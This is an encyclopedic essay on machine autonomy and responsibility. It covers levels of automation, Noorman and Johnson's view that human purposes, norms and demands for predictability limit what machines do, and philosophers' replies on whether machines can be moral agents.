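# How human purposes, norms and demands for predictability limit the autonomy of machines

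## What it means for a machine to act on its own

Machine autonomy is a machine's capacity to carry out a task for some time without direct human intervention. Robot vacuum cleaners, aircraft on autopilot, driverless taxis and software agents that repair programs overnight all have it. Engineers design and measure this capacity, while philosophers of technology argue over what it amounts to and, above all, who or what sets its limits. Merel Noorman and Deborah Johnson argue that people set these limits by giving machines their purposes, surrounding them with norms and refusing to use machines they cannot predict. Others think that people are losing control of the machines they make that learn from data, or that technology as a whole develops in ways nobody chose. Part of the difficulty is that engineers took the word "autonomy" from moral and political thought, and many people still hear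 the older meaning in it.

### Two senses of one word

"Autonomy" comes from the Greek *autos*, self, and *nomos*, law, so to be autonomous is to live under one's own law. The eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant thought a will autonomous when it freely follows the moral law, whatever the person's inclinations. *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) summarises Kant's account and a later one based on people's desires about their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting it. On the later account, he is autonomous to the extent that he can step back from the craving and endorse or reject it. Both accounts describe moral autonomy, a person's capacity to govern their own conduct by reasons and ends they accept as their own. People have it in degrees, children less than adults, and addiction or manipulation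 can reduce it.

Engineers usually mean something much less demanding by "autonomy", which doesn't involve reasons or ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), computer scientists tend to use the word for a system's ability to perform complex tasks by itself, for long periods, in surroundings that nobody can fully predict. Kim and colleagues reviewed 500 research papers on human-robot interaction that had "autonomy" or a related word in the title, abstract or keywords. In 238 of them the word was only a label, as in "autonomous vehicle". Another 235 stated or implied a definition, and 178 of those meant the absence of a human operator. Because studies use the word differently, their results can seem to conflict. One experiment found that people trust a robot more as its autonomy rises, and another found that they trust it less.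 Kim and colleagues suggest that both may be right, because the first seems to have measured how little the operator intervened and the second how sophisticated the robot's thinking was.

A robot vacuum shows how easily the two senses of autonomy are confused. After its owner presses a button and leaves for work, it covers the floor, steers round the chairs and returns to its dock, so in the engineering sense it is fully autonomous for that task. If it catches a cord and pulls a lamp off a table, this autonomy doesn't make it answerable for the damage. The principle that whoever acts autonomously must answer for what they do is true only of beings that could have weighed reasons and held back, and the vacuum is autonomous only in the sense that it runs without an operator.

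Leaving a machine to run unattended carries risks whether or not the machine has a will of its own. A robot vacuum running for an hour in an empty house can still break a lamp, so it matters to the owner that nobody is watching it. People make the same mistake in the other direction when they argue that no machine is really autonomous because none has a will, and that leaving one alone is therefore no special worry.

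Roboticists disagree about who sets the machine's goal, a feature that brings the two senses closer together. In *Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, Beer, Fisk and Rogers collected definitions from the robotics literature. In one, the system pursues goals that its human operators assign, while in another it acts "in pursuit of its own agenda". Their own definition covers both goals that people give to the robot and goals that the robot creates, which suits their purposes but does not settle the disagreement. Much depends on what counts as creating a goal. A vacuum whose program works out which room to clean first has, in a sense, created a goal, but only as a step towards the clean floor that its owner wanted.

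### The ten levels of automation

The best-known attempt to grade machine autonomy came from research on remote-controlled underwater vehicles with sensors and mechanical arms. A robot that could do such work entirely alone was appealing, but nobody knew how to build one, so the practical problem was how to divide the work between a human operator and a computer. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out ten ways to do this.

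At level 1, in the condensed wording that later writers usually reprint, "the computer offers no assistance; the human must take all decisions and actions." The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". At levels 7 to 9 it acts and then reports to the human, every time at level 7, on request at level 8, and only when it chooses to at level 9. At level 10 "the computer decides everything, acts autonomously, ignoring the human."

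The step from level 5 to level 6 is probably the most important on the list, though it looks small. If the operator is away, a machine at level 5 does nothing, while one at level 6 goes ahead.

Sheridan explained in a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that the levels were a reply to the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. He and Verplank never intended them as guidance for designers. Matthew Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues point out in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011) that the original table ran to three pages, showed the human's part next to the computer's, and covered only "a single elemental decisive step". Level 10 therefore meant that a computer took one step without a human. Over the years researchers applied the list to whole machines and whole missions, and it came to look like a ladder with full autonomy at the top. The motor industry's scale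 for driving automation, from level 0 to level 5, has the same shape.

### What a machine can do and what it may do

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) argue in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* that autonomy can't be ranked on a single scale because it combines two things that vary separately. These are self-sufficiency, which is what a machine can do unaided, and self-directedness, which is what it is allowed to do unaided.

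Bradshaw and colleagues use NASA's early Mars rovers as an example of under-reliance, which is high self-sufficiency with low self-directedness. The rovers could do more by themselves than NASA let them do, but a mistake on Mars would have been very expensive, so a large team of engineers directed them closely. The opposite error is over-trust, as when someone lets a robot vacuum run on an upstairs landing although it cannot detect stairs. When a machine is low in both self-sufficiency and self-directedness, people carry the burden of the work. Designers aim to raise both together, but the people working alongside a very capable and very free machine may then be unable to tell what it is doing or what it will do next.

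The rover does not fit well anywhere on a single scale. Johnson and colleagues had made a similar point with a machine at roughly level 6, which finds the options, selects one and acts, all at a human's request and subject to a human's approval. Judged by its level, the machine seems semi-autonomous. Judged by self-sufficiency, it is fully autonomous because it does all the work of the task, but judged by self-directedness, it is not autonomous at all. They also doubt that the levels are in the right order. A computer that only offers options ranks low, but if it filters those options and the human has no other way to discover them, the filtering may already have decided the outcome.

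The size of the task matters too. Johnson and colleagues discuss the driverless cars in the Urban Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Cars that could find their way round the course were fully autonomous at that task, but might still have been unable to go out for groceries. Some that failed the course could follow an empty road well. If the task is small enough, almost any machine is fully autonomous, including a thermostat, which Bradshaw and colleagues credit with an admirable degree of both qualities as long as it stays in the kind of house it was made for. Autonomy on this view is a relation between a machine, a task and a situation, so calling a machine "autonomous" without naming the task leaves out necessary information.

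Other researchers have divided the ladder differently. Shneiderman (2020) separates the degree of automation from the degree of human control and argues that designers should aim for high levels of both. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in medical care, uses a separate dimension for who sets the goals, approves risky actions, can override the system and remains accountable.

Bradshaw and colleagues describe self-directedness as freedom from outside control, but also as something people grant, since only people decide how much authority to delegate to a machine. The Mars rovers fit both descriptions. Another machine might act outside the control that people meant to keep, through a fault or because nobody was paying attention, and it would then have a freedom that no one had allowed. Evidence, beyond these definitions, is needed to establish how often that happens.

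### Self-governing within programmed boundaries

Bradshaw and colleagues were responding to *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice. The Board defined autonomy as whatever lets a system carry out a given action automatically, or govern itself "within programmed boundaries". It added that human operators supervise all autonomous systems at some level, and that designers build limits on what the computer may do into the software. It also advised the Pentagon to abandon levels of autonomy, because one system can be at several levels at once. For example, a drone may hold its own course between waypoints while a person decides where to point the camera.

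This is an official statement of the constraint view, and the Board had a reason to favour it. It believed that the armed forces were underusing proven functions such as automatic take-off and landing, partly because some military leaders imagined computers acting out of control, and a definition that includes boundaries could reassure them. But "at some level" is a loose phrase, and boundaries can be wide. Kim and colleagues contrast a robot whose programmer specifies each move (forward one metre, turn left, forward one metre) with one whose programmer specifies only the destination. Both robots stay within programmed boundaries, but the second robot's programmer does not know what route it will take.

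The boundaries in the software also do not determine how people will use the machine. The Board noted with admiration that troops in combat had often used unmanned systems in ways that the engineers had not anticipated and the official requirements did not cover.

### Machines among people

For this reason many philosophers and sociologists prefer to study the sociotechnical system, which is a machine together with the people, rules and practices that make it work. The Mars rover's system includes its engineers and NASA's attitude to risk. Even the vacuum depends on an owner who empties it and picks the cables off the floor, and on a manufacturer that must meet electrical safety standards.

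The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses as a case, shows what a narrower view would miss. Over two years in the 1980s, it gave massive overdoses to six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. The software had errors, but the manufacturer had also tested it inadequately, the interface was bad, people had too much confidence in the program, and the follow-up to accident reports was poor. One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages, most of them harmless, that she had got used to ignoring them.

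Who was responsible? Philosophers disagree about the details of moral responsibility, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three conditions that most accounts share:

- **Causal control.** The person's action contributed to the outcome, and the person had some control over what happened.
- **Knowledge.** The person was able to consider the likely consequences.
- **Freedom.** The person could choose how to act, and outside forces did not wholly determine the choice.

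The Therac-25 operator helped cause an overdose without knowing that the machine was about to deliver one. Designers, testers and managers also contributed, and perhaps no single contribution would have killed anyone without the others. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. It makes blame hard to apportion, but people can still be blamed, since many of those involved could have acted otherwise.

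The machine meets at most the causal half of the first condition. Most philosophers agree that present computers are not morally responsible agents, although some, such as Daniel Dennett, have thought that a future computer could be. Freedom in the third condition is close to moral autonomy, so the mistake about the vacuum is more than a poor choice of words. Anyone who takes "autonomous machine" to imply that kind of freedom assumes that the machine meets the hardest of the three conditions just because no operator is present.

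### One machine, or technology as a whole

The term "autonomous" is also used in a debate about technology as a whole. When the French sociologist Jacques Ellul and the American political theorist Langdon Winner wrote about autonomous technology, they were asking whether technology develops independently of human choice. Whether a particular machine acts independently of its operators is a separate question, and an answer to one does not settle the other. If a law required a human to approve every movement of every robot, each robot would have very little autonomy, yet companies might still feel compelled to buy robots because their competitors had. Conversely, if a town debated and voted to use an unsupervised street-sweeping machine, the machine would operate independently, but its use would be the result of human choice.

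Evidence needs sorting in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy maintains that technical artefacts shape human action without determining it. One of its examples is the alcohol lock, which keeps a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. Some drivers got around early versions with an air pump. This is good evidence that a device leaves its users some choice in how they act, but much weaker evidence that a society could decide to do without cars.

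Noorman and Johnson's claim mainly concerns the first question, but it also bears on the second, because purposes and norms are how a society would steer technology, if it can steer it at all. A norm here is any standard, formal or informal, about what people or machines should or should not do. Predictability is how well people can say in advance what a machine will do in given circumstances. The question is how far human purposes, norms and demands for predictability limit what machines do on their own, and whether those limits hold as machines learn more and need less help.

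## The view that people set the limits of machine autonomy

In several papers from around 2014, Merel Noorman and Deborah Johnson developed the view that human purposes, norms and demands for predictability limit machine autonomy. Johnson was a professor of applied ethics in the engineering school of the University of Virginia, and Noorman was a researcher at the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences in Amsterdam. Much of their work on this was about military robots. Some philosophers had argued that such robots would one day act so independently that nobody could fairly be held responsible for the harm they did, which they called a responsibility gap. Noorman and Johnson thought this fear rested on a mistaken idea of how machines become autonomous. Their view and others close to it can be called the constraint account.

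### Opening the black box

Noorman and Johnson start from the claim that "autonomy" is a metaphor when applied to robots. A drone that flies a route by itself resembles a self-governing person in one respect, since no one else is steering. Engineers can use the metaphor without harm. In *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2014), Johnson and Noorman grant that it helps computer scientists explain how a new machine would work and gives them a goal. They list engineering uses of the word that range from a high level of automation to merely having sensors and responding to them.

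The metaphor causes trouble when people outside engineering take it in its moral sense. They may then think that the robot is responsible for its own behaviour, which is the same mistake as with the vacuum cleaner, or that the people around it are less responsible.

The metaphor also leads people to treat the robot's autonomy as a black box, a single unit whose workings they don't examine. If a drone turns away from its route, "because it is autonomous" sounds like an explanation, but an engineer would still want to know what the sensors registered, which rule or learned response produced the turn, and who had decided that the drone could leave its route without asking.

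Noorman and Johnson then examine how developers understand and create autonomy, and find a division of labour between people and machines. Johnson and Noorman describe how this works in a car in *Principles for the Future Development of Artificial Agents*. In a conventional car, the driver steers and presses the pedals, and the machinery does the rest. The designers of an autonomous car move some of the driver's tasks to the machine and leave others with people, such as maintaining the software and deciding when and where to go. This does not give the car a will, and the manufacturer, the owner and the authority that licenses the car all keep duties of their own.

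Once the human decisions behind a robot's autonomy are visible, the question about responsibility changes from whether anyone can answer for the robot to who decided that it should do a certain task unsupervised, what evidence they had, and whose job it was to keep watch.

The two philosophers also compare such machines with people who act for a client. Tollon's *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?* explains the idea with share trading. An investor once had to telephone a stockbroker, who found a buyer or seller. Now a program makes the trade within limits that the investor sets, although nobody specifies each step. Like a broker, the program is independent within the terms of a commission. Johnson and Noorman accept the comparison only up to a point, because a traffic light and a police officer can do the same job at a junction without being morally alike.

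Others have reached a similar position by studying how people work with machines. *Bounded Autonomy* (Schraagen, 2024) borrows from the idea of bounded rationality, which holds that people reason well only within the limits of their time and information. Schraagen thinks the autonomy of military systems is bounded too, and that talk of unbounded autonomy is misleading.

Examining how a machine works inside shows that calling it "autonomous" doesn't establish who is in charge. It doesn't show that the limits on the machine are tight, because designers can leave much of its behavior open. Judging how tight the limits are requires looking at what they are and how they work.

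### Three kinds of limit

These authors mention many ways in which people limit a machine's autonomy. The headings of purpose, norms and predictability organize what they write, and some cases fit under more than one.

A purpose is what designers, buyers or users want a machine to achieve. It determines the machine's task and therefore what counts as failure. A robot vacuum that leaves half the carpet dirty has failed even if every motor turned exactly as programmed. Staying out of the garden is not a failure, because nobody wanted the vacuum there. Johnson and Noorman argue in the *Principles* that however long the chain of devices, it ends with people who have goals, such as winning a battle.

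Human purposes begin to limit machines long before anyone switches them on. Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, points out that what is technically feasible depends partly on what people choose to pursue, because researchers have to keep working on a problem and funders have to keep paying them. A capability that nobody wants may therefore never become possible.

A single machine often serves several people's purposes at once. Noorman's entry on computing in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of software that removes unsuitable posts from a website. Its behaviour reflects what the developers, their managers and the client thought unsuitable, who may not have agreed. Users also add purposes of their own, and some have used mobile phones as parts for roadside bombs, which the makers did not intend. On the constraint account, a phone in a bomb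 still serves a human purpose, though not its maker's, so the account does not imply that the purposes will be good.

Norms determine which ways of achieving a purpose are acceptable. A cash machine exists to hand out money. It could do that fastest by paying anyone who asked, but banks expect it to pay only the account holder, and its designers build that expectation in. The philosopher James Moor used cash machines to illustrate what he called implicit ethical agents, machines that contain their makers' ethics but do no moral reasoning.

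Other norms apply to the people who use machines. The roboticists Robin Murphy and David Woods wrote three laws of robotics as alternatives to the ones in Isaac Asimov's stories, which govern how robots behave. Murphy and Woods's first law forbids people to deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it jointly meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.

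Norms also make some machines possible. Johnson and Noorman observe that an autonomous car can navigate traffic partly because human drivers have learned to stop at red lights and keep to their lanes. If drivers followed no rules, the same car could do much less by itself.

The last heading covers demands for both predictability and reliability, which are easy to confuse. Reliability is how often a machine performs its task correctly under stated conditions. A vacuum that cleans the whole floor every time is reliable, even if it takes a different route each day and nobody can predict its path. A vacuum that jams on the same rug every morning is predictable but unreliable.

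Buyers, regulators and insurers apply these demands when they decide whether and where to release a machine. They often approve it only for an operating domain, a set of conditions of place, weather and task. When Johnson wrote about driverless cars in 2014, nobody knew whether companies such as Google would persuade regulators and the public that the cars were safe enough. Johnson expected the need to persuade them to affect the cars' design, which would mean that the demand for predictability shapes a machine years before any official sees it.

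### A drone that lands on an aircraft carrier

Johnson and Noorman's example of a misleading claim about autonomy concerns a drone that can take off from an aircraft carrier and land on it by itself. The US Navy was already catapulting Hellcat fighters without pilots from the carrier *Shangri-La* in the 1940s, according to *Unmanned Mission Command, Pt. 1*, from the Center for International Maritime Security. A person in another aircraft, up to 30 miles away, could control them. The X-47B, an experimental drone that flew from a carrier almost 70 years later, was new because a computer controlled it.

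The purpose of a drone's automatic landing on a ship is to get the drone back on a moving deck in a condition to fly again. Engineers use that purpose to decide what to work on and what to count as failure, such as missing the deck or hitting a parked aircraft. It gives them no reason to let the drone decide where the ship should go.

People also decide what the aircraft is for once it has taken off. The X-47B had shown promise for long-range attack, but according to CIMSEC the Navy decided for the time being to buy a surveillance aircraft. Majumdar (2014), in *The Legal and Moral Problems of Autonomous Strike Aircraft*, likewise reported that the planned aircraft would not penetrate enemy defences to attack. The Navy thus turned away from a line of development that engineers had begun. Its reasons may have had nothing to do with autonomy; cost is one possibility. Such reasons would still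 count as human purposes, but that category is so broad that limits of this kind are easier to identify afterwards than to predict.

Norms would have restricted the aircraft even if the Navy had wanted it to attack. American defence policy required designers to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Rear Admiral Mat Winter, who was responsible for the programme, told the press that the planned aircraft would be autonomous but have a "man-on-the-loop", a person who watches and can step in. The Air Force's long-term plan for unmanned aircraft, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, had a similar rule that humans would still be able to change the level of autonomy to suit the phase of the mission. An aircraft could then land by itself after a flight in which it had not been free to fire a weapon.

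The demand for predictability shows in the phrase "normal conditions". Johnson and Noorman explain that when engineers call a drone autonomous, they may mean that it takes off, lands and flies between set points without help under such conditions. When conditions are irregular, an operator may still have to monitor the drone, which she can only do if she has been following its status all along and understands it. Calling the drone autonomous therefore leaves out the operator and her demanding job.

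The deck crew need to know where the drone will land, because they, the fuel and the other aircraft are close by, but nobody on the ship needs to predict every small correction it makes on its approach. Commanders were slow to trust this kind of assurance. In a passage that CIMSEC quotes, the Defense Science Board described their doubt that autonomous functions would work "as intended in all situations". The Air Force had also been slow to adopt drones in general, until their advantages over piloted aircraft proved compelling in many applications. Mistrust delayed those machines but did not stop them, so a demand for predictability may limit autonomy only until machines build up a track record.

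### How the limits combine

The account can be pictured as three overlapping circles. One contains everything that would be useful for a machine to do, another everything that norms permit, and the third everything that people can predict well enough to accept. The area where all three overlap contains what people allow the machine to do unsupervised. The circles are only an illustration, as are the table's entries, which describe an imaginary carrier drone.

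| Behaviour | Useful? | Permitted? | Predictable enough? | Allowed unsupervised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing in ordinary weather | Yes | Yes | Yes, after testing | Yes |
| Landing in a storm worse than any in the tests | Yes | Yes | No | No, an operator decides |
| Choosing and attacking a target | To some commanders | No | Doubtful | No |
| Flying loops over open sea | No | Perhaps | Yes | No, nobody builds it in |

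The table shows why a technical advance may not increase a machine's autonomy. If engineers test the drone in worse storms and it lands safely, the second row changes to "yes". The same effort spent on recognising targets would not change the third row unless the rule on human judgment also changed, and officers, lawyers and politicians would have a say in that.

In practice, the limits set by purposes, norms and demands for predictability affect one another. How much predictability people want depends on the purpose, since a two-metre error that is harmless in the middle of the ocean is serious over a ship's deck. Norms often state how much proof of predictability is enough. An urgent purpose can also loosen the other limits, as when a country at war accepts weapons that it would have kept in testing in peacetime.

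The three circles describe what people authorise a machine to do, but a faulty machine can act outside all of them. A drone that crashes into the ship's tower, for example, is doing nothing useful, permitted or expected. On the constraint account, the crash is a failure to keep the machine within its limits, and the next step is to find out who was responsible.

People can also set limits without watching the machine as it operates. Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, argued in 2026 that armed forces may permissibly use some weapons that select and attack targets without human input or oversight at the time. They can restrict the operation and the kinds of target beforehand, and Wood thinks this keeps the lines of responsibility and control clear. Many opponents of such weapons would disagree, but his argument has the same form as the constraint account, which does not by itself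 rule out any particular weapon.

### Responsibility practices

Limits like these work only if somebody expects to be held responsible for breaking them. Noorman and Johnson therefore pay close attention to responsibility practices, the established ways a community assigns, teaches and enforces responsibility. They think the usual question of whether a particular individual had enough control to deserve blame is too narrow for work that people do together and with machines.

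They illustrate how a practice operates with a newly hired engineer. She learns her duties from managers and colleagues, from manuals, codes of ethics and regulations, and by watching how people behave. By taking the job, she accepts these duties. If she neglects them, a colleague may speak to her privately or a manager may raise it at her annual review. After a disaster on the scale of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the public may demand an explanation from the whole profession. A soldier who launches a drone learns his responsibility in much the same way, from orders, training, military culture and seeing others held to account.

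Responsibility practices can be unsettled or disputed. When a search engine returns pornography in answer to an innocent query, some people blame the person searching, and others blame the engine's designers or the website's owners. *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies* (Noorman, 2013) examines a larger case, the arrival of drones in the US armed forces. Pilots needed new skills and commanders needed new strategies, and the forces had to work out again who was responsible for what. Noorman describes this as a continuing negotiation over what the technology should do and what responsibility should mean.

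Johnson takes the core of such a practice from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify what he did. The forum can question him and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. After an accident there are usually several actors, and each would answer for their own part, while the machine would not be accountable. If the carrier drone hit the deck too hard, an inquiry could ask the designers whether the landing software was adequate, the manufacturer whether the parts met their specifications, the manual's writers whether the instructions were clear, and the operator whether she followed them.

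A company that expects such an inquiry has a reason to test its machines more thoroughly. It also has a reason to shift the blame, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges. In the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum noticed that software companies were using licence agreements to claim ownership of their programs while disclaiming accountability for how well they worked. Such licensing is also a responsibility practice, but it weakens the demand for reliability.

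### The recommendations and the decision to trust

Johnson and Noorman presented a draft of their recommendations to a small group of experts at the University of Virginia in January 2013 and revised it in the light of the comments. They call their subject "artificial agents", a term that covers both software, such as search engines, and robots. One principle governs all the advice: responsibility for the behaviour of artificial agents resides with human beings. The four recommendations, in brief, are these:

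1. **Treat an artificial agent as a sociotechnical system.** A robot that moves around a hospital to deliver remote care depends on engineers who test it. It also depends on managers who check, before buying it, that it will not disrupt the hospital's procedures, and on whoever trains the staff.
2. **Deal with responsibility early.** Public debate about liability for driverless cars took off only after Google began testing them on the street, by which time the designers had already made many of the decisions. Building in a device that records events before a crash is an example of acting sooner.
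3. **Say exactly what "autonomous" means.** Developers who need funding may be tempted to exaggerate, and a law for driverless cars would not suit cars that only park themselves.
4. **Think in terms of responsibility practices.** Organisations should develop them alongside the machine, so that people know their duties before it goes into use.

The advice is for financiers, journalists and policy makers as well as engineers, since all of them influence what gets built.

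The hardest case for this view is learning machines, whose behaviour comes from data or experience as well as from rules their makers wrote. If a machine changes as it operates, its makers may be unable to predict what it will do next. Johnson and Noorman accept this, and expect people to understand in general how such machines work without being able to control them directly or predict them fully in a particular situation. The important questions are then about reliability and safety, and people decide whether these are good enough for the task.

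They conclude from this that if someone releases a machine for which nobody can fairly be held responsible, the reason will be human decisions, not the complexity of the technology. People will have decided "to trust particular learning algorithms" and to do without practices that hold a human responsible.

Johnson stresses that these are separate decisions. A society could allow an unpredictable machine on the roads and still make its manufacturer pay for every injury. Strict liability already works in a similar way, making a party answerable for harm whether or not it was at fault. Engineers can also choose to make a machine that no one understands, one that is open to inspection, or one in which people control some levels of behaviour and leave others free.

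The reply keeps people responsible, but it makes the demand for predictability a weaker limit than it first seemed. If people can decide to trust an algorithm whose behaviour they cannot foresee, they can waive the demand whenever the benefits look large enough. On the constraint account, unpredictable machines may therefore still leave the laboratory, but only if someone decides to release them.

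### What people do and what they ought to do

This view combines the descriptive claim that people set the limits of what machines do by themselves with the normative claim that people should set those limits and remain responsible for what the machines do. Its holders often state the two claims together. The *Principles*, for example, starts from the premise that humans "are and always should be" responsible for the behaviour of machines.

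These claims need different kinds of support. Evidence for the descriptive claim comes from how people develop and use machines. Johnson relies on historians and sociologists who describe technology as the outcome of bargaining between engineers, funders, regulators, the press and the public, with no fixed path. She cites a 2012 Pentagon publication, which favoured robots that support human decisions over more independent ones, as a sign that even military robots could develop in more than one direction. The publication states an intention, so it is weak evidence of what armed forces went on to build, but it shows that another direction was under discussion.

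Such evidence cannot establish the normative claim, because people might set the limits badly or excuse themselves from the consequences. Johnson's main reason for keeping humans responsible is that it keeps pressure on developers to make machines safe and reliable. Another reason is that predictions can help bring about what they describe. If experts keep saying that no one can be held responsible for future machines, the public may get used to the idea, and engineers may stop looking for designs that would keep someone responsible.

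Johnson and Noorman quote with approval the computer scientists Abe Mamdani and Jeremy Pitt, who want an identifiable person to take responsibility for "all possible behavior" of a software agent while it acts for its owner. The owner need not approve each action. This rule is about who should bear a risk, and it applies whether or not the owner foresaw what the agent would do. Someone who thinks it unfair to blame people for what they could not foresee will want a further argument.

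Johnson has also sounded more confident about the future at some times than at others. Reason's *Deborah Johnson on Human Responsibility Keeping Robots in Check* reports her as writing that, judging by past experience, liability, insurance and public criticism will ensure that humans take responsibility for their robots. In the 2014 paper, she allows that people might one day accept machines for which no human is responsible, and says only that there are good reasons to resist this. The recommendations make more sense on the more cautious view. There would be little need to urge engineers and legislators to keep people responsible if existing institutions were certain to do so, and no point in urging them if people had no influence over how machines develop.

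## How philosophers have received the account

Few philosophers have answered Noorman and Johnson directly. In spring 2026, the citation registry Crossref counted 47 citations of their 2014 paper on the autonomy of military robots. Scopus, another database, lists 716 for *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004). The comparison is rough, since databases count differently and the older paper had a ten-year start, but it shows where most of the discussion has taken place. Philosophers have argued more about the underlying claim that a machine cannot be a moral agent than about purposes, norms and predictability. If some machines could be moral agents, people might have to share responsibility with them and might need a better justification for limiting what they do.

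### Agents without minds

The argument of *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning the set of features that someone chooses to observe when describing a system. At a given level, a system counts as an agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptive. It is interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing its state, autonomous if it can also change its state without a stimulus, and adaptive if it can change the rules by which its state changes. This is a very weak sense of autonomy, since even a clock that chimes on the hour has it.

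An email filter might sort messages as they arrive, clear out old ones every night, and revise its sorting rules when users correct it. Judged by what a user can see, it meets all three conditions. An engineer who can read the whole program may see one fixed procedure that includes the steps for revising the rules, and at that level the filter is not adaptive. For Floridi and Sanders, then, one must choose a level before saying whether the filter is an agent.

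Floridi and Sanders define an agent's morality by a threshold. Suppose the filter must never delete a message from a hospital. The filter is good if all its actions respect that threshold and evil if any action violates it. They call this "mind-less morality" because it requires no feelings, free will or mental states.

Floridi and Sanders also separate accountability from responsibility, comparing machines to dogs. A dog can save a life or ruin a carpet, and people train or correct it without thinking it morally responsible. People could likewise modify or delete a harmful program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Floridi and Sanders saw this separation as an advantage, because people would no longer feel forced to find a guilty human when the machine's behaviour was too complex to blame anyone fairly.

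In *Computer systems* (2006), Johnson replied with a more traditional test. Behaviour counts as action only if an internal state of the agent causes an outward event, and that event affects someone it can help or harm. Johnson grants that computers can meet these conditions. If the filter deletes a job offer, its internal state causes the deletion, which harms the applicant. But the internal state must also include beliefs, desires and an intention to act, and Johnson thinks such an intention can come only from freedom, which computers don't have.

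She calls computers moral entities, rather than morally neutral things like falling rocks, because they carry human intentions. People make a filter to respond in a certain way to certain input, for example, and it does so even while they are asleep. She wants moral evaluation to cover the designer, the machine and the user together.

Johnson replies that some levels of abstraction are irrelevant to moral agency, namely those that separate a machine's behaviour from the people who design and use it. She argues that we see a computer as a solid, self-contained thing only by mentally removing it from its surroundings. In 2008 she and the computer scientist Keith Miller added that describing computers this way can be dangerous when it hides the people behind a system, and that descriptions used to settle responsibility should keep computers tethered to those people.

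Whether the description needs to include people depends on its purpose. Someone who only wants to stop the filter from deleting hospital messages can ignore its makers and fix the rule, but anyone asking why it went into use untested, or who will compensate a patient who missed an operation, has to include people. Even the remedy that Floridi and Sanders propose, deleting a harmful program, usually needs a person to carry it out. Noorman argued similarly in 2009 that treating the machine as accountable postpones the question of who must account for the conditions in which it operates.

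In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), Frances Grodzinsky, Keith Miller and Marty Wolf used Floridi and Sanders' method to argue against their conclusion. They compared a user's view of a program with its designer's view. A program may look independent to its user while its designer can see that it follows a table of instructions it cannot alter. In that case, they held the designer fully responsible. They argued that the designer of a program that can rewrite its whole table would still bear strong responsibility, having chosen to release something with that power.

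Other philosophers have looked for a middle position. John Sullins thinks a robot could be a full moral agent if it did the work of a human nurse without direct control and understood its duties to patients. Joanna Bryson accepts that people may be able to build machines with the necessary capacities but sees no good reason to do so. For her, a moral agent is whatever a society holds responsible for its actions, so societies can decide not to give machines that status. Her view is close to Noorman and Johnson's view that responsibility gaps come from human decisions, and it does not depend on what machines will be unable to do.

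Philosophers also disagree about punishment. Robert Sparrow and others say that nobody can hold a machine responsible because it cannot suffer. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* replies that engineers could eventually build military robots that respond to criticism and blame without feeling pain. Changing a robot's behaviour by blaming it would be useful, but punishment also lets victims see that someone has answered for a wrong, and it is doubtful that punishing a robot incapable of pain would do this.

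### Whether installed values can be a machine's own

In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä claim that a robot with every capacity a critic might ask for would still lack moral autonomy because of how it got those capacities. They grant the robot these capacities because arguments that machines are not moral agents often name a missing one, such as emotion or self-awareness, and roboticists can answer that they will build it into the next generation.

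Three years earlier, Hakli and Mäkelä had set out the argument in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, using a story from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who loves her work and does it twelve hours a day, every day. Her colleague Beth is equally talented, but after years of reflection she values many other things more than philosophy. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers, who replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it, and approves of her new life when she reflects on it. The two women are alike in every relevant psychological respect, yet Mele judges that only Ann is autonomous. If he is right, autonomy depends partly on a person's history.

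The step from Beth to robots goes through Mele's notion of a compelled value. A value is compelled when a person cannot get rid of it, or even bring about conditions in which they could, and did not arrange this themselves. Hakli and Mäkelä then reason as follows:

1. A robot needs some objective in order to do anything at all, including learn.
2. Its designers supply that objective, for example as a reward function, a formula that scores how well the robot is doing.
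3. The robot apparently cannot get rid of the objective, which is therefore compelled.
4. Whatever the robot learns grows out of the compelled objective, so the resulting actions are not autonomous in the sense that moral responsibility requires.

On this argument, learning does not make a machine morally autonomous, even when it leads to behaviour that surprises the designers. That would help the constraint account with its hardest case, the unpredictable machine.

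One objection is that parents, schools and genes also give children values long before they can assess them. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that outside influence does not by itself destroy autonomy, and that the kind of influence matters. They imagine a boy whose tyrannical father, a soldier, raises him to be a soldier too. He becomes a mercenary, grows uneasy about the killing and, after a crisis, becomes a peace activist who has given up nearly everything he was taught. They doubt that a robot could do the same.

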